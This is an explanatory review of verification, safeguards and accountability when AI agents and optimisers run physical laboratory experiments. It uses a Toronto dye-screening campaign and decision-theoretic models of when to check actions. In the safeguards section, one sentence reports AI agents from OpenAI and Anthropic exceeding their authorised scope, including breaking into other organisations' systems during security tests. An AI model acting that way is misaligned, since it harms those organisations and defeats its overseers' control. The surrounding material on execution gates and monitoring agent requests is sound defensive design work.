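# Verification and accountability for autonomous AI in physical experiments

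## What an autonomous laboratory does and how its decisions are checked

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the measurements guide the next choice. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build these laboratories mostly to search for things such as reaction conditions with a higher yield, a thin film that conducts better, or an enzyme that survives heat. In some of them, an agent now chooses the experiments. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by calling tools such as databases and instruments. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes self-driving laboratories from high-throughput experimentation, where machines produce data quickly but people have often designed every experiment beforehand.

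A bad decision by this software can use up a sample, break an instrument, hurt someone or put a false measurement into the record. Someone has to check whether the machines followed the program's instructions and whether the measurement supports the conclusion, and someone has to be accountable if the answer to either question is no.

### One experiment through the cycle

Work in an autonomous laboratory repeats a cycle of designing an experiment, making the samples, testing them and analysing the measurements. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up at the University of Toronto in which it is fairly easy to see who decides what. The reaction uses an oxidant to join two molecules of p-toluidine, a simple aromatic compound, into a dye. The aim is to find which oxidant, and how much of it, gives the most dye. Each candidate recipe has its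 own small well in a plate, and following one well is enough to see how the process works.

At the design stage, a researcher supplies the objective. In this case, the agent proposed the screen (six oxidant systems at four amounts each, plus four controls) from the oxidants the laboratory had. Chemists then reviewed the proposal, including the recipe for each well, such as two molecules of oxidant for every molecule of p-toluidine.

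Making the sample means putting 0.1 millilitres of p-toluidine solution, containing two micromoles of the compound, into the well and adding oxidant and water to bring the total to 0.2 millilitres. This stage requires a decision about whether the contents are close enough to the recipe to continue. The agent was not authorised to make that decision, because the limits the researcher approved for it covered only measurements. Written plans also tend to fail at this stage. Coley, who has built synthesis robots, writes in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026) that AI-generated recipes lack much of the detail needed at the bench, and that sticky powders and viscous liquids cause further problems.

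At the test stage, the agent chooses which well to inject next into a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its molecules by mass. Each injection is part of a campaign, a series of experiments with one objective and one set of limits. The researcher approves the objective, metric, instrument method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted wells once, in advance. The agent needs no further approval within those limits, but it cannot operate the instrument directly. It submits a request, which the laboratory's own software accepts or refuses. The researcher can stop everything at any point.

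The agent then analyses the result to judge whether the signal comes from the dye or the sample transfer failed, and it chooses the next well. Chemists reviewed its interpretation of the spectra.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more finely than four stages. It lists six decisions that a laboratory can delegate: bringing sample and instrument together, preparing the sample, selecting the next experiment, choosing how to measure, interpreting the signal, and confirming the result. The scientific objective is not on the list, because a person or an institution supplies it. A laboratory can delegate any subset of the six, so readers learn very little from the claim that "an AI ran the experiment" unless they are told which decisions the AI made.

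### Scripts, optimisers and agents

A scripted robot repeats a sequence that a person wrote. A typical example is a liquid handler that fills a plate from a list, which a person can read in full before the run. In self-driving laboratories, the handling is usually still scripted, and only the choice of experiment is autonomous. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, reviewed the well-known platforms and found that most of the robots carry out fixed actions in a fixed layout, with little ability to perceive or recover from an error, while a separate algorithm decides what to try next.

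That algorithm is typically an optimiser. A person fixes the variables and their permitted ranges. The program then uses Bayesian optimisation, in which it fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the outcome of untried combinations and its uncertainty about each, and proposes the combination that looks most worth measuring, either because the prediction is good or because the uncertainty is large. The mobile robotic chemist of 2020, a robot that moves around an ordinary laboratory and operates its equipment, worked this way. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) reports that it ran 688 experiments in eight days in search of better catalysts for making hydrogen from water, and that its search used no chemical theory. Whoever approves the ranges has, in a sense, approved every recipe the optimiser can propose, but a combination can be dangerous even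 if each range looks harmless on its own.

A language-model agent starts from a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, writes code and calls tools. Coscientist connected the language model GPT-4 to document search, code execution and laboratory automation; ChemCrow gave a language model 18 chemistry tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) credits both with closing parts of the cycle in a bounded apparatus, but says that neither is a general scientist able to work unattended. An agent has no built-in list of permitted recipes, so unless someone adds external limits, as the Toronto group did, it could request something nobody foresaw. Unlike an optimiser, it also produces explanations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can run a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and attach an invented mechanism to it, which the assay would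 not reveal because it tests only whether the result occurred.

Greater autonomy does not necessarily produce better evidence. Xu and colleagues observe that a scripted platform with hardly any adaptive decisions can produce very rigorous evidence if it couples execution tightly to validated analysis.

The history roughly follows the same stages. Tobias and Wahab trace the first published closed loops to the 1980s, when a chromatography system adjusted its own solvents to separate compounds better (1982) and a robot arm with a spectrophotometer optimised reactions (1988). King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990, so he apparently doesn't count those machines as AI. King led the team behind Adam, reported in 2009, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, grew the yeast to test them and revised the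 hypotheses. It eventually identified three genes for an enzyme in lysine production. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, but Tobias and Wahab cite a contemporary's caution that its accuracy depended on the extensive biological model people had given it. Eve, also from King's team, applied the approach to drug screening in 2015, and the mobile robotic chemist followed in 2020. Coscientist and ChemCrow introduced language models in 2023 and 2024, and agents like Toronto's now run campaigns on real instruments.

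### Two scales of autonomy

Beal and Rogers (2020), in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering*, adapted the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. Tobias and Wahab use a close relative that starts at level 1. Put together, the two versions come to roughly this:

| Level | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Essentially nothing | Everything |
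| 1, assisted | Single tasks, such as pipetting | Set up each task and do the rest |
| 2, partial | Fills in details of a plan, checks its operation against known problems | Connect the stages, interpret results |
| 3, conditional | Runs several complete cycles, interprets routine analyses | Deal with anomalies, take over when a batch ends |
| 4, high | Carries out all protocols and routine analysis | Supply the goals and starting hypotheses |
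| 5, full | The whole scientific method | Set goals, restock and maintain, receive results |

The two versions differ at level 4, where Beal and Rogers have people interpret the data in light of the goals and adjust the plan, while Tobias and Wahab let the system revise its own hypotheses.

Tom and colleagues score hardware and software separately from 0 to 3, in a second scale that Tobias and Wahab reproduce. Hardware scores 0 if experiments are manual, 1 if one task is automated, 2 if a workflow is automated, and 3 if people only restock, reset and maintain the laboratory. Software scores 0 if people choose everything, 1 if a computer picks the experiments for one cycle, and 2 if it picks them over many cycles. At 1 and 2, people still define the search space, meaning the variables and values allowed. At 3, the computer defines the search space too. An overall level 4 requires at least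 2 on both scores, and level 5 requires 3 on both.

Keeping the scores separate matters because two laboratories at overall level 2 can need different checks. In one, the workflow is fully automated but a person chooses every experiment, so someone needs to check the machines' handling. In the other, a computer chooses experiments over many cycles while a person does all the bench work by hand, so someone needs to check the software's choices.

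Other single-number scales have similar problems. In *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) rate a project by its least automated part. They place a battery-testing project at level 2 because people had to load the cells and start and stop the cycling, although software did all the analysis, interpretation and decision-making. Reviewers also disagree about which level a given machine has reached. Beal and Rogers, like Tobias and Wahab, put the mobile robotic chemist at level 3, but *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts it at level 4. Tobias and Wahab put the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, at level 4 and hold that nobody has reached level 5, but *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts the A-Lab at level 5.

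*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) defines its levels of autonomy largely by who may authorise an action, which is the more useful question for deciding what to check. At the third level, a person authorises key steps or resolves exceptions. At the fourth, the system acts alone within a predefined safe domain, and even the fifth keeps explicit safety, resource and access controls. So far, responsibility for the conclusions doesn't change with the level. Hung and colleagues note that it stays with scientists even when robots perform the experiments.

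### What each kind of check establishes

Suppose the recipe for the Toronto well calls for two equivalents of oxidant (two molecules for each molecule of p-toluidine), or four micromoles in all. This amount is the commanded condition. The amount the dispenser delivered is the realized condition, and the amount the instruments reported is the observed condition. The three can differ, so the value of a check depends on which quantity it measures. Xu and colleagues write that a balance measures delivery, while a camera view of a robot near a vessel may not.

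Verification is checking that a plan, action or record meets its stated specification. Examples include weighing the well to check that the amount of oxidant is within tolerance, and comparing the agent's request with the list of approved methods. An execution gate is software or hardware that must accept a proposed action before an instrument performs it. An interlock is a simpler mechanism that prevents a hazardous operation whatever the planning software requests. For example, a lock can keep a furnace door shut while the furnace is hot.

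Validation is the process of checking whether a method or system is fit for its intended use, including whether a measurement supports the claim made from it. In the dye reaction, for example, a chemist could rank the oxidants by how much p-toluidine disappears. Every measurement could meet its specification and the ranking would still be wrong, because some oxidants consume the starting material but make little dye. *Physical AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction between executing planned operations reliably and producing claims that survive scrutiny. It criticizes evaluations for tending to measure the first when most of the value lies in the second.

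Calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known reference values, with an uncertainty. Here, someone would inject solutions with known amounts of dye and record the signal from each, so that the signal from the well can be converted to an amount with a stated error. Measurement provenance is the record linking a reported value to its sample, instrument, calibration, settings, processing and the people or software involved. For the well, it would link the reported yield to the raw file, the injection and a position on a particular plate. If someone prepares the well again, the new sample needs a new identifier, or the two samples' records will merge.

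Independent confirmation tests a result without relying on the original analysis, through either a repeat or a measurement by a different method. Injecting from the same well twice is weak confirmation, because any mistake in filling the well affects both injections. A fresh preparation exposes that mistake, but its result can still be wrong if the assay is flawed.

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The Toronto system attributes each action to the authenticated owner of the project, so if the agent uses up a sample on a pointless injection, the log identifies that owner. Accountability also requires the owner to be able to explain why the limits allowed the injection.

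### The same mistake in code and in a well

A programmer might edit the routine that converts equivalents into volumes and mistakenly double its output. In an ordinary software project, a test would run the routine on a recipe with a known result and fail because the volume was twice what it should be. It takes the programmer a few minutes to restore the previous version exactly, correct the edit and run the test again.

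Suppose the edit reaches the dispenser. The robot puts eight micromoles of oxidant into the well and reports a completed step. The oxidant begins to react and cannot be removed, and at the higher dose more of the p-toluidine may turn into something other than dye. The instrument then uses up a little of the sample and returns an accurate measurement of the wrong mixture, which the database records under "two equivalents". The software uses that false point when it picks the next experiment. Xu and colleagues give the general rule that, unless the record stores the realized condition, the program updates its estimates from what it commanded and not from what occurred. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that one such observation can distort later decisions. To recover, someone has to notice the error, discard the point, revisit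 every choice that relied on it and prepare a new well.

A software test would have caught this bug before the dispenser moved, so ordinary programming practice is part of the remedy. But software tests would not detect a worn syringe that delivers the wrong volume. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) lists misaligned robots and malfunctioning hardware among the disruptions that real laboratories face.

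An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone with an acceptable amount of money, time and material. Digital actions can be irreversible, and physical ones are often reversible. Nobody can unsend an email or recover the only copy of a deleted data file, while a robot arm that picks up the wrong vial can usually put it back. How much loss is acceptable depends on the circumstances. Spoiling a well of p-toluidine wastes a little reagent and some time if there is more in the bottle, but the same dispensing error in the only sample of a rare material ends the experiment. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* applies this reasoning to whole institutions. It treats full autonomy as a reasonable aspiration for a chemistry or microscopy laboratory that runs its own equipment, but as an unacceptable risk at a shared national facility, where a failure at an experimental station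 is expensive and every user brings a different experiment.

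## Theory: why irreversible steps and uncertain measurements call for earlier checks

Before taking a step that cannot be undone, an experimenter wants to know whether it will go right. This is hard to predict in a laboratory because many important conditions, such as the amount in a well or the wear in a syringe, are hidden until someone measures them, and the measurements can be wrong. Decision theory has a standard model for choosing under these conditions, which a laboratory can use to work out which checks are worth making and when.

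### The experiment as a partially observed decision problem

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the decision maker never sees the state itself, only measurements that depend on it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, write a laboratory as a list of seven items, ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. For the dye well in the Toronto screen, they would mean roughly this:

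| Symbol | Meaning | In the dye well |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible physical states, which are hidden | The real contents of the well, its temperature, the wear in the syringe |
| A | The available actions | Dispense oxidant, wait, inject, stop |
| T | The probability that an action turns one state into another | The chance that a command for four micromoles leaves only three in the well |
| R | The reward for an action in a given state | The value of a usable yield, less reagents and instrument time |
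| Ω | The possible observations | Balance readings, chromatograms, error codes |
| O | The probability of each observation, given the new state and the action | The chance that a well containing dye gives a detectable peak |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards | How much a result next week counts against one today |

Zhang and colleagues leave T and R unspecified in their current software, so for now this formulation helps organise the problem but cannot be used to compute the best action.

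Because the state is hidden, the decision maker works with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility. Every observation changes the belief by Bayes' rule: multiply the probability of each possibility by how likely it made the observation, then rescale so that the total is one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the next experiment from such a belief. The program picks the action with the highest value of

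expected usefulness + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

where η, λ and κ are weights. Someone has to set them, so a judgement about how much a lost sample matters enters the campaign before the first experiment.

Many experiments need a simpler model than this. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) treats a single expensive measurement as a contextual bandit, in which each choice returns one outcome and the program need not plan several steps ahead. A multi-stage synthesis needs the fuller model because a mistake at one stage may only show up several stages later. Irreversible steps also call for the fuller model. If an experiment uses up a rare sample, it changes the choices available for the next one, even if each experiment has only one step. Xu and colleagues conclude that when preparation is expensive or irreversible, the selection rule should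 assign a value to keeping options open.

### Commanded, realized and observed conditions

Xu and colleagues use separate symbols for the command (u), the realized condition (x) and the observation the instruments return (o). The realized condition depends on the command, the sample, the state of the apparatus and any disturbance. The chemistry responds to x, which is missing from a record of only u and o.

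They illustrate the gap with invented numbers. A robot receives a command for 200 microlitres and delivers either 200 or 188, with equal probability. The reaction works at 200 and fails at 188. After many runs, a model given only the commands and outcomes correctly predicts that the reaction will succeed half the time. But it cannot distinguish an unreliable reaction from an unreliable dispenser, and its prediction will be wrong in any laboratory with a better dispenser. Weighing each delivery would show that the reaction always works at 200 microlitres and that this dispenser delivers that volume half the time.

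Real dispensers have this problem. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which air-displacement pipettes stopped transferring accurately above a viscosity of 100 centipoise (water is about 1). The experimenters used a balance to tune the suction and dispensing speeds, which reduced the error to 5% for liquids of up to 1,275 centipoise, though only on the pipettes they tested. Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues (2026), in *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, add that dosing errors, differences in stirring and sensor drift affect the records of high-throughput experiments. They want laboratories to investigate these effects by deliberately varying the conditions before trusting a model trained on the data.

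Repeating the experiment doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. A weaker signal could come from a weaker reaction, delivery of too little material or a drifting detector, and a change in one can mask a change in another. Xu and colleagues show that if two explanations predict the same records for every experiment the laboratory can run, no number of repeats will distinguish them. The laboratory then needs a different kind of measurement, such as a blank (a run without the sample) to test for contamination or a reference material of known composition to test the detector.

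### Three closures and how each fails

Xu and colleagues use the word "closure" for a feedback loop that connects two things which could otherwise drift apart.

Operational closure connects the intended protocol to the experiment that physically took place. It can fail even when the system makes good decisions, because the actual condition may still fall outside the protocol's tolerance, for example if the dispenser releases too little. In early trials for *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robots doing laboratory work, a system built on a GPT model chose the correct standard weight in all ten trials but completed the task in only eight.

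Epistemic closure connects the results to a belief and to the choice of the next experiment. Suppose a chemist wants to rank all six oxidants, but the program uses its remaining injections to fine-tune the amount of the current leader. Even if every injection runs perfectly, the chemist still won't have a ranking.

Evidential closure connects the record to the claim. It fails, for example, if nobody compared the supposed dye peak with authentic dye or prepared the winning well a second time, even if the deliveries were accurate and the choices sensible.

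A single score, such as the best yield so far, does not distinguish between these failures. A pump that delivers too little and a badly chosen recipe both lower the score, so a low score alone can't show whether to repair the pump or change the selection rule. Xu and colleagues warn that a system tuned on such a score can raise its throughput without producing better evidence.

Checks before an action mostly serve operational closure, and the evidence for a claim has to come afterward. But some later checks depend on preparation done beforehand. For example, a chemist cannot add a reference compound to a sample that the instrument has already consumed.

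### When a check before acting pays

Suppose a laboratory could check a program's proposed action before carrying it out, perhaps by having a person read the recipe, running a simulation, or using an execution gate that compares the request with approved limits. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss that the check could still prevent. If the check catches a share d of wrong actions, it reduces the average loss by p·d·L.

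Against this, the laboratory pays the cost of checking, c, every time. It also pays when the check refuses a correct action. Correct actions make up a share 1 − p of the total, the check wrongly refuses a fraction f of them, and each false refusal costs B in delay and rework. The check therefore pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 2% of proposed actions are wrong (p = 0.02). The check costs $3, catches 80% of the wrong actions (d = 0.8) and refuses 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05), and each false refusal costs $20. The right-hand side is then $3 plus $0.98, or $3.98. Dividing by p·d, which is 0.016, gives a threshold of about $249. With these numbers, the check is worth running on a sample that took a week to make but not on an ordinary well of p-toluidine.

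L counts only the loss that the check can still prevent, so timing matters a great deal for irreversible steps. Suppose a wrong dispense would ruin a $400 sample and waste another $100 in instrument time and misdirected experiments. Before the dispense, L is $500 and the check is worth its $3 cost. Afterward, the sample is already lost and L is only $100, so the check is no longer worth $3.

Checks after the step are still useful. A balance under the well can detect a worn syringe, which a check of the plan cannot. If weighing costs 50 cents, catches 95% of delivery errors and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged, it is worth doing when the remaining loss is above about $37. A laboratory with a valuable sample would want to check the recipe before dispensing and weigh the well immediately afterwards.

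In software, c is often close to zero. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studied checks that take microseconds to milliseconds to run on an agent's shell commands and code edits. It argues for checking before the action in software too, because a wrong command that raises no error can do damage that later tests and repairs never fully undo. In the laboratory, c tends to be higher and less of the loss can be recovered afterwards.

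Besides acting immediately or checking first, an agent can decline to act. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, analyse agents that act on stored information that may be out of date. In their example, an agent can reasonably use a stored delivery address unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. They prove that as the stakes rise, the best choice moves from acting, to checking, to declining without a check, provided the check takes few enough resources to be worth using at all. Declining eventually becomes the best choice because an imperfect check misses some errors, and at high enough stakes the expected loss from those misses is enough on its own to rule out acting.

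The same illustrative numbers also imply a ceiling on L, above which declining the action is cheaper than checking it. Declining costs $20 when the action would have been correct, or $19.60 on average. Checking costs $3.98 plus an average of 0.004 × L for the errors it misses, so the ceiling is about $3,900. If the check caught 99% of errors, the ceiling would rise to about $78,000, so a laboratory with a very valuable sample should look for a better check before giving up on the experiment.

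Wang and colleagues also stress that a check has value only if its result can change the decision. If the robot will go ahead regardless, the check adds its cost c without reducing the laboratory's expected loss. In a simulated software environment, their method cut the cost of checking by 34% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. Its gate approved no harmful actions, but it approved only about 44% of proposed actions overall. They did not test the method on physical equipment.

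### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, which work well for cheap actions that a laboratory repeats thousands of times but poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $2 million fire. The check would save $1.60 on average and cost about $4, so by the formula the laboratory should skip it. Few people would accept this if someone could be standing next to the apparatus. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases from the trade-off. In their model, an estimate of low risk never relaxes a mandatory interlock or exposure limit.

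Often nobody knows p either. With a $1,000 loss and the other numbers as before, the check pays if more than about 0.5% of actions are wrong. A laboratory would need around 600 consecutive error-free actions under comparable conditions to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. A new agent has no such record, and when an agent proposes something unfamiliar, any record it has comes from different conditions.

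The value of d is just as uncertain. *LabRobFail* (2026) trained a model to recognise robot failures in chemistry laboratories. When the model supervised tasks live in simulation, it raised task success by 4 to 16 percentage points, but the researchers had injected the faults, and real ones may be harder to spot. A check can also share the mistake it should catch. If one faulty conversion routine supplies both the volume for the dispenser and the expected volume for the checker, the two will agree and d for that error will be zero.

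### Diagnosing a missing signal

If the instrument detects no product in a well, the reaction may have failed, or the robot may never have transferred the sample. Liu and colleagues report that the agent in the Toronto campaign flagged two such wells as possible failed transfers.

Suppose 5% of transfers fail, a failed transfer never gives a product signal, and 20% of properly transferred reactions give none either. Out of 1,000 wells, 50 have failed transfers and give no signal, and neither do 190 of the other 950. Failed transfers therefore account for 50 of the 240 empty results, or about 21%. A program that recorded every empty result as "this recipe does not work" would be mislabeling a failed transfer about one time in five.

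An internal standard makes it much easier to distinguish failed transfers from genuine negatives. The standard is a known amount of an unreactive compound that the chemist adds before the transfer, so that it travels with the sample. Suppose it is missing from the measurement in 98% of failed transfers and 1% of successful ones. Among the 240 empty results, it will be missing from 49 of the 50 failed transfers and about 2 of the 190 genuine negatives. If both product and standard are missing, the chance of a failed transfer is therefore about 96%. If the standard is present, the chance falls to roughly 0.5%, and the chemist can be fairly confident that the reaction gave no detectable product.

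The calculation assumes that the standard tests the step in doubt. A standard added after the transfer will show up whether or not the transfer worked, and a standard in the p-toluidine solution will not reveal that the robot failed to add the oxidant.

*AI for Science in Space* (2026) separates three outcomes that can all look like a low value: a valid experiment that didn't produce the material, an unreliable measurement, and an operational failure such as a blocked line. If the program scores all of them as low, it learns a false relationship between recipe and result. But blaming the hardware for every disappointing result throws away real negative results.

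*La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports a case from a working laboratory in which an agent's first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, although the automated analysis had passed. The agent checked the raw spectrum and found only baseline where the product's peak should have been, which suggested that the product was absent rather than that the software had missed its peak. But the spectrum would look the same there if the reagents had never reached the vial, so checking it tests the analysis without showing whether the transfer worked.

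The same system was set to halt after five zero-yield or no-peak results in a row. At the illustrative rates above, five consecutive empty wells would occur by chance about once in 1,250 sequences, so a halt would be well justified. The rule can use up five samples before it acts, which is tolerable when reagents are cheap but means it can't protect a unique specimen. An optimiser could also trigger the rule by exploring conditions that yield nothing, even if no equipment is broken.

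### Diagnosis can use up or alter the sample

In textbook decision theory, free information never hurts, because the decision maker can always ignore it. Xu and colleagues point out that this requires the diagnostic to leave the sample, the apparatus, the budget and the remaining options unchanged. Many laboratory tests fail that condition, so the researchers' model treats diagnosis as an action with its own penalty, which includes a term for irreversible change.

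If a sample is large enough for three injections, and the plan needs one to measure the yield and another to confirm the product by a different method, the chemist can use only one to check the instrument. A second check would use up the sample needed for the confirmation. Imaging can also harm a sample, since light bleaches fluorescent dyes and can damage living cells.

Retrying is riskier in a laboratory than in software because physical steps often can't be undone. A program can usually request a web page twice without consequence. But if a robot repeats a dispense that seemed to fail but had actually half succeeded, the well now holds one and a half doses. Xu and colleagues want laboratories to declare, for each operation, whether the robot can safely repeat it, whether discarding and remaking the sample would fix a failure, or whether the operation permanently uses up the sample.

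The test should depend on which part of the experiment is in doubt. Preparing a fresh sample checks how the robot filled the well, but it wastes material if the detector only needed recalibrating.

### How small errors compound

Small error rates accumulate over a long protocol. If each of 50 steps works 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, all 50 will work in only about 78% of runs (0.995^50). For 95% of runs to finish without an error, each step would have to work about 99.9% of the time.

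If a check catches 80% of the errors at each step in time for the robot to correct them, the error rate per step falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the share of clean runs rises from 78% to about 95%. If the robot cannot correct a step afterwards, the check has to come before the step.

Errors at different steps may not be independent. A miscalibrated pipette, for example, causes errors in many steps of the same run. For the same average error rate, more runs are then free of errors, but the bad runs contain more of them. Replicates made with that pipette will also agree with each other, and their agreement may be mistaken for confirmation.

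Late discovery of an error also wastes more work in a long protocol. If an error is equally likely at any of 50 steps and the only check comes at the end, every failed run uses all 50. With a perfect check after every tenth step, a failed run would stop after 30 on average. Standard Bayesian optimisation cannot make such a decision partway through a run because it uses only the final measurement. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) compares it with a version that uses measurements taken partway through and can change the remaining steps. L also grows as the protocol advances, because a sample at step 45 already has 44 steps of work in it, so the case for checking an irreversible step is strongest late in the protocol.

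### How a false reading misdirects later experiments

An error that enters the record can do more damage than the loss of one sample. Suppose an optimiser predicts a 50% yield for an untried recipe, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and assumes that its assay has a standard deviation of 5 points. The transfer fails, the assay returns zero, and the program records the zero as a yield. A standard model with normally distributed errors weights the prediction and the reading by the inverse of their variances, 1/100 and 1/25, which cuts the predicted yield to 10%. The standard deviation of the prediction also falls from 10 points to about 4.5, as it would for any reading. The model assumes that similar recipes give similar yields, so its predictions for those recipes fall too. If the true yield was 70%, the program is now unlikely to retest the recipe and correct the error.

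*Robust Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Likelihood* (2017), which dealt with tuning machine-learning systems, distinguishes falsely bad readings from falsely good ones. Both distort the model, but a falsely good reading can also end up as the reported optimum. In a laboratory, a falsely good reading leads to more experiments nearby, which may expose the error but use more samples. A falsely bad reading steers the search away, so the error can go undetected through the end of the campaign.

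Scoring failed experiments as zero distorts the results, and leaving them out can too. If a recipe yields 60% and two of ten transfers fail, scoring the failures as zero gives an average of 48%, while dropping them gives the right answer if the failures were random. But if the best recipes make the thickest liquids, and the pipette fails to transfer thick liquids, the remaining data will understate what those recipes can do. Xu and colleagues therefore keep every attempt in the history with its status, so that a failed transfer changes the estimate of the robot's reliability and a valid negative result changes the estimate of the chemistry.

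Statisticians have also built optimisers that give less weight to surprising readings. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) notes that failed set-ups, contamination and faulty sensors routinely violate the usual assumptions, and presents a method that tolerates errors of any size. This protects the search from extreme values, but a real discovery can also produce one. To tell an error from a discovery, the laboratory needs a physical measurement such as the internal standard, which someone must have added before the transfer.

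## Proposed safeguards between an AI's plan and the instrument

A laboratory needs several kinds of checks on an agent's actions before they happen, because a test that catches a wrong unit will not detect a dangerous reaction. Liu and colleagues credit earlier work, including the 2025 *Nature Reviews Chemistry* article *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, with making the case for human oversight, interlocks and auditable records. They add that it is still unclear how these safeguards should fit together in one laboratory. Engineers published several answers in 2026 but have tried few of them on real equipment.

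### One heating command, step by step

Suppose an agent wants to heat the mixture in vessel 3 to 75 °C and hold it there for 30 minutes. A chemist has set a limit of 80 °C because the mixture starts to decompose above that. For the heater, we can use an example of a machine-readable description from Zhang and colleagues, which allows a target between 4 and 150 °C and a hold time in seconds.

The description is a schema, a list of the fields a request must contain and the type, unit and range of each. Checking a request against the schema catches a missing target or a temperature written as a word. It also catches some unit errors. If the agent sends 75 °C in kelvin, as 348, the software rejects the number as out of range. But if the agent sends a hold time of 30, meaning minutes, and the field is in seconds, the request passes and the heater holds the temperature for half a minute. Similarly,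 an old recipe might call for 122 °F, which is 50 °C, and the heater would accept 122 as a temperature in Celsius.

The range is based only on the heater, so a request for 95 °C would pass even though it is 15 degrees too hot for the mixture. The software therefore also needs the chemist's limit, although it cannot check whether that limit is correct.

Next, the software reserves the heater so that another program can't change the target temperature halfway through. For operations that need more than one device, Zhang and colleagues propose that each device confirm it is ready before any starts. This would catch, for example, a cooling unit still busy with another experiment. But a reservation only binds programs that use the same system. It won't stop a person from turning a knob, and it doesn't show whether vessel 3 is on the heater.

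None of these checks covers the chemistry. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in the Toronto system, whose checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether the experiment is hazardous. The gap mattered less there because the agent only chose which finished reactions to measure, but a heating command needs a hazard review. ChemCrow, for instance, screens requested compounds against lists of controlled substances and weapons precursors and checks for explosive hazards, according to *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes software that first simulates the plan and rejects it if the reagents could react dangerously or if it exceeds a container's capacity or the maximum stirring speed. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety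 agent, El Agente Seguro, to assess the hazards before a researcher approves the campaign's limits.

Lists of dangerous compounds and incompatible pairs can miss hazards that depend on quantity, order or speed. For example, two liquids might react gently if a pump slowly adds one to the other, but boil over if it adds everything at once. A reviewing agent could in principle consider the whole procedure, but it may make the same mistakes as the planning agent.

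An experiment can also be safe but unauthorised. Before a request reaches the Toronto instrument, software on the laboratory's server checks whether a researcher has enabled the agent, whether the emergency stop is active and whether the request fits the approved limits. A second program confirms that the sample exists and that the request stays within the owner's project. A third, on the instrument's own computer, checks the method against an approved list and confirms that the instrument is free.

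These checks rejected several requests during the real campaign, but they would miss any mistake within the limits, such as 57 °C instead of 75 °C. They also depend on nobody changing the limits by another route. In Toronto, the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so an increase from 20 to 30 injections went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step.

The Toronto agent has no direct connection to the instrument, which is a sensible precaution. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, including by breaking into other organisations' systems during security tests. A laboratory's limits should therefore not depend on the model complying with them.

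Once the heating request passes, the software sends it and waits for a reply. In Zhang and colleagues' design, "accepted" means only that the command has joined the heater's queue. "Completed" means that the temperature has stayed stable for a set time, and a monitor tracks the readings in between. Keeping the two replies separate allows the software to detect a heater that accepts the command but doesn't warm up. It doesn't reveal a misplaced thermometer, which might measure the heater's metal block at 75 °C while the mixture is at 68 °C.

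Confirmation can also fail when a measurement cannot tell two compounds apart. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. Standard mass spectrometry could not distinguish them, so the system continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of the same mass by their structure.

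### Checking the whole plan

A plan can be wrong even if every command in it is acceptable. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of materials-design software that loads a dataset, trains a model on some of its columns and uses the model to search for new materials. Each request may have the right format even if the columns don't exist in that dataset, or the model predicts a different property from the one the search needs. Checking each request separately would miss these errors, but checking the whole workflow could catch them before anything runs.

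A laboratory equivalent would be a plan that puts the solvent in vessel 2 and then heats vessel 3. The software could detect this error only if someone had declared that the heating step requires a filled vessel. Even then, it would only compare the plan's steps with each other, so it wouldn't detect that the solvent bottle was empty.

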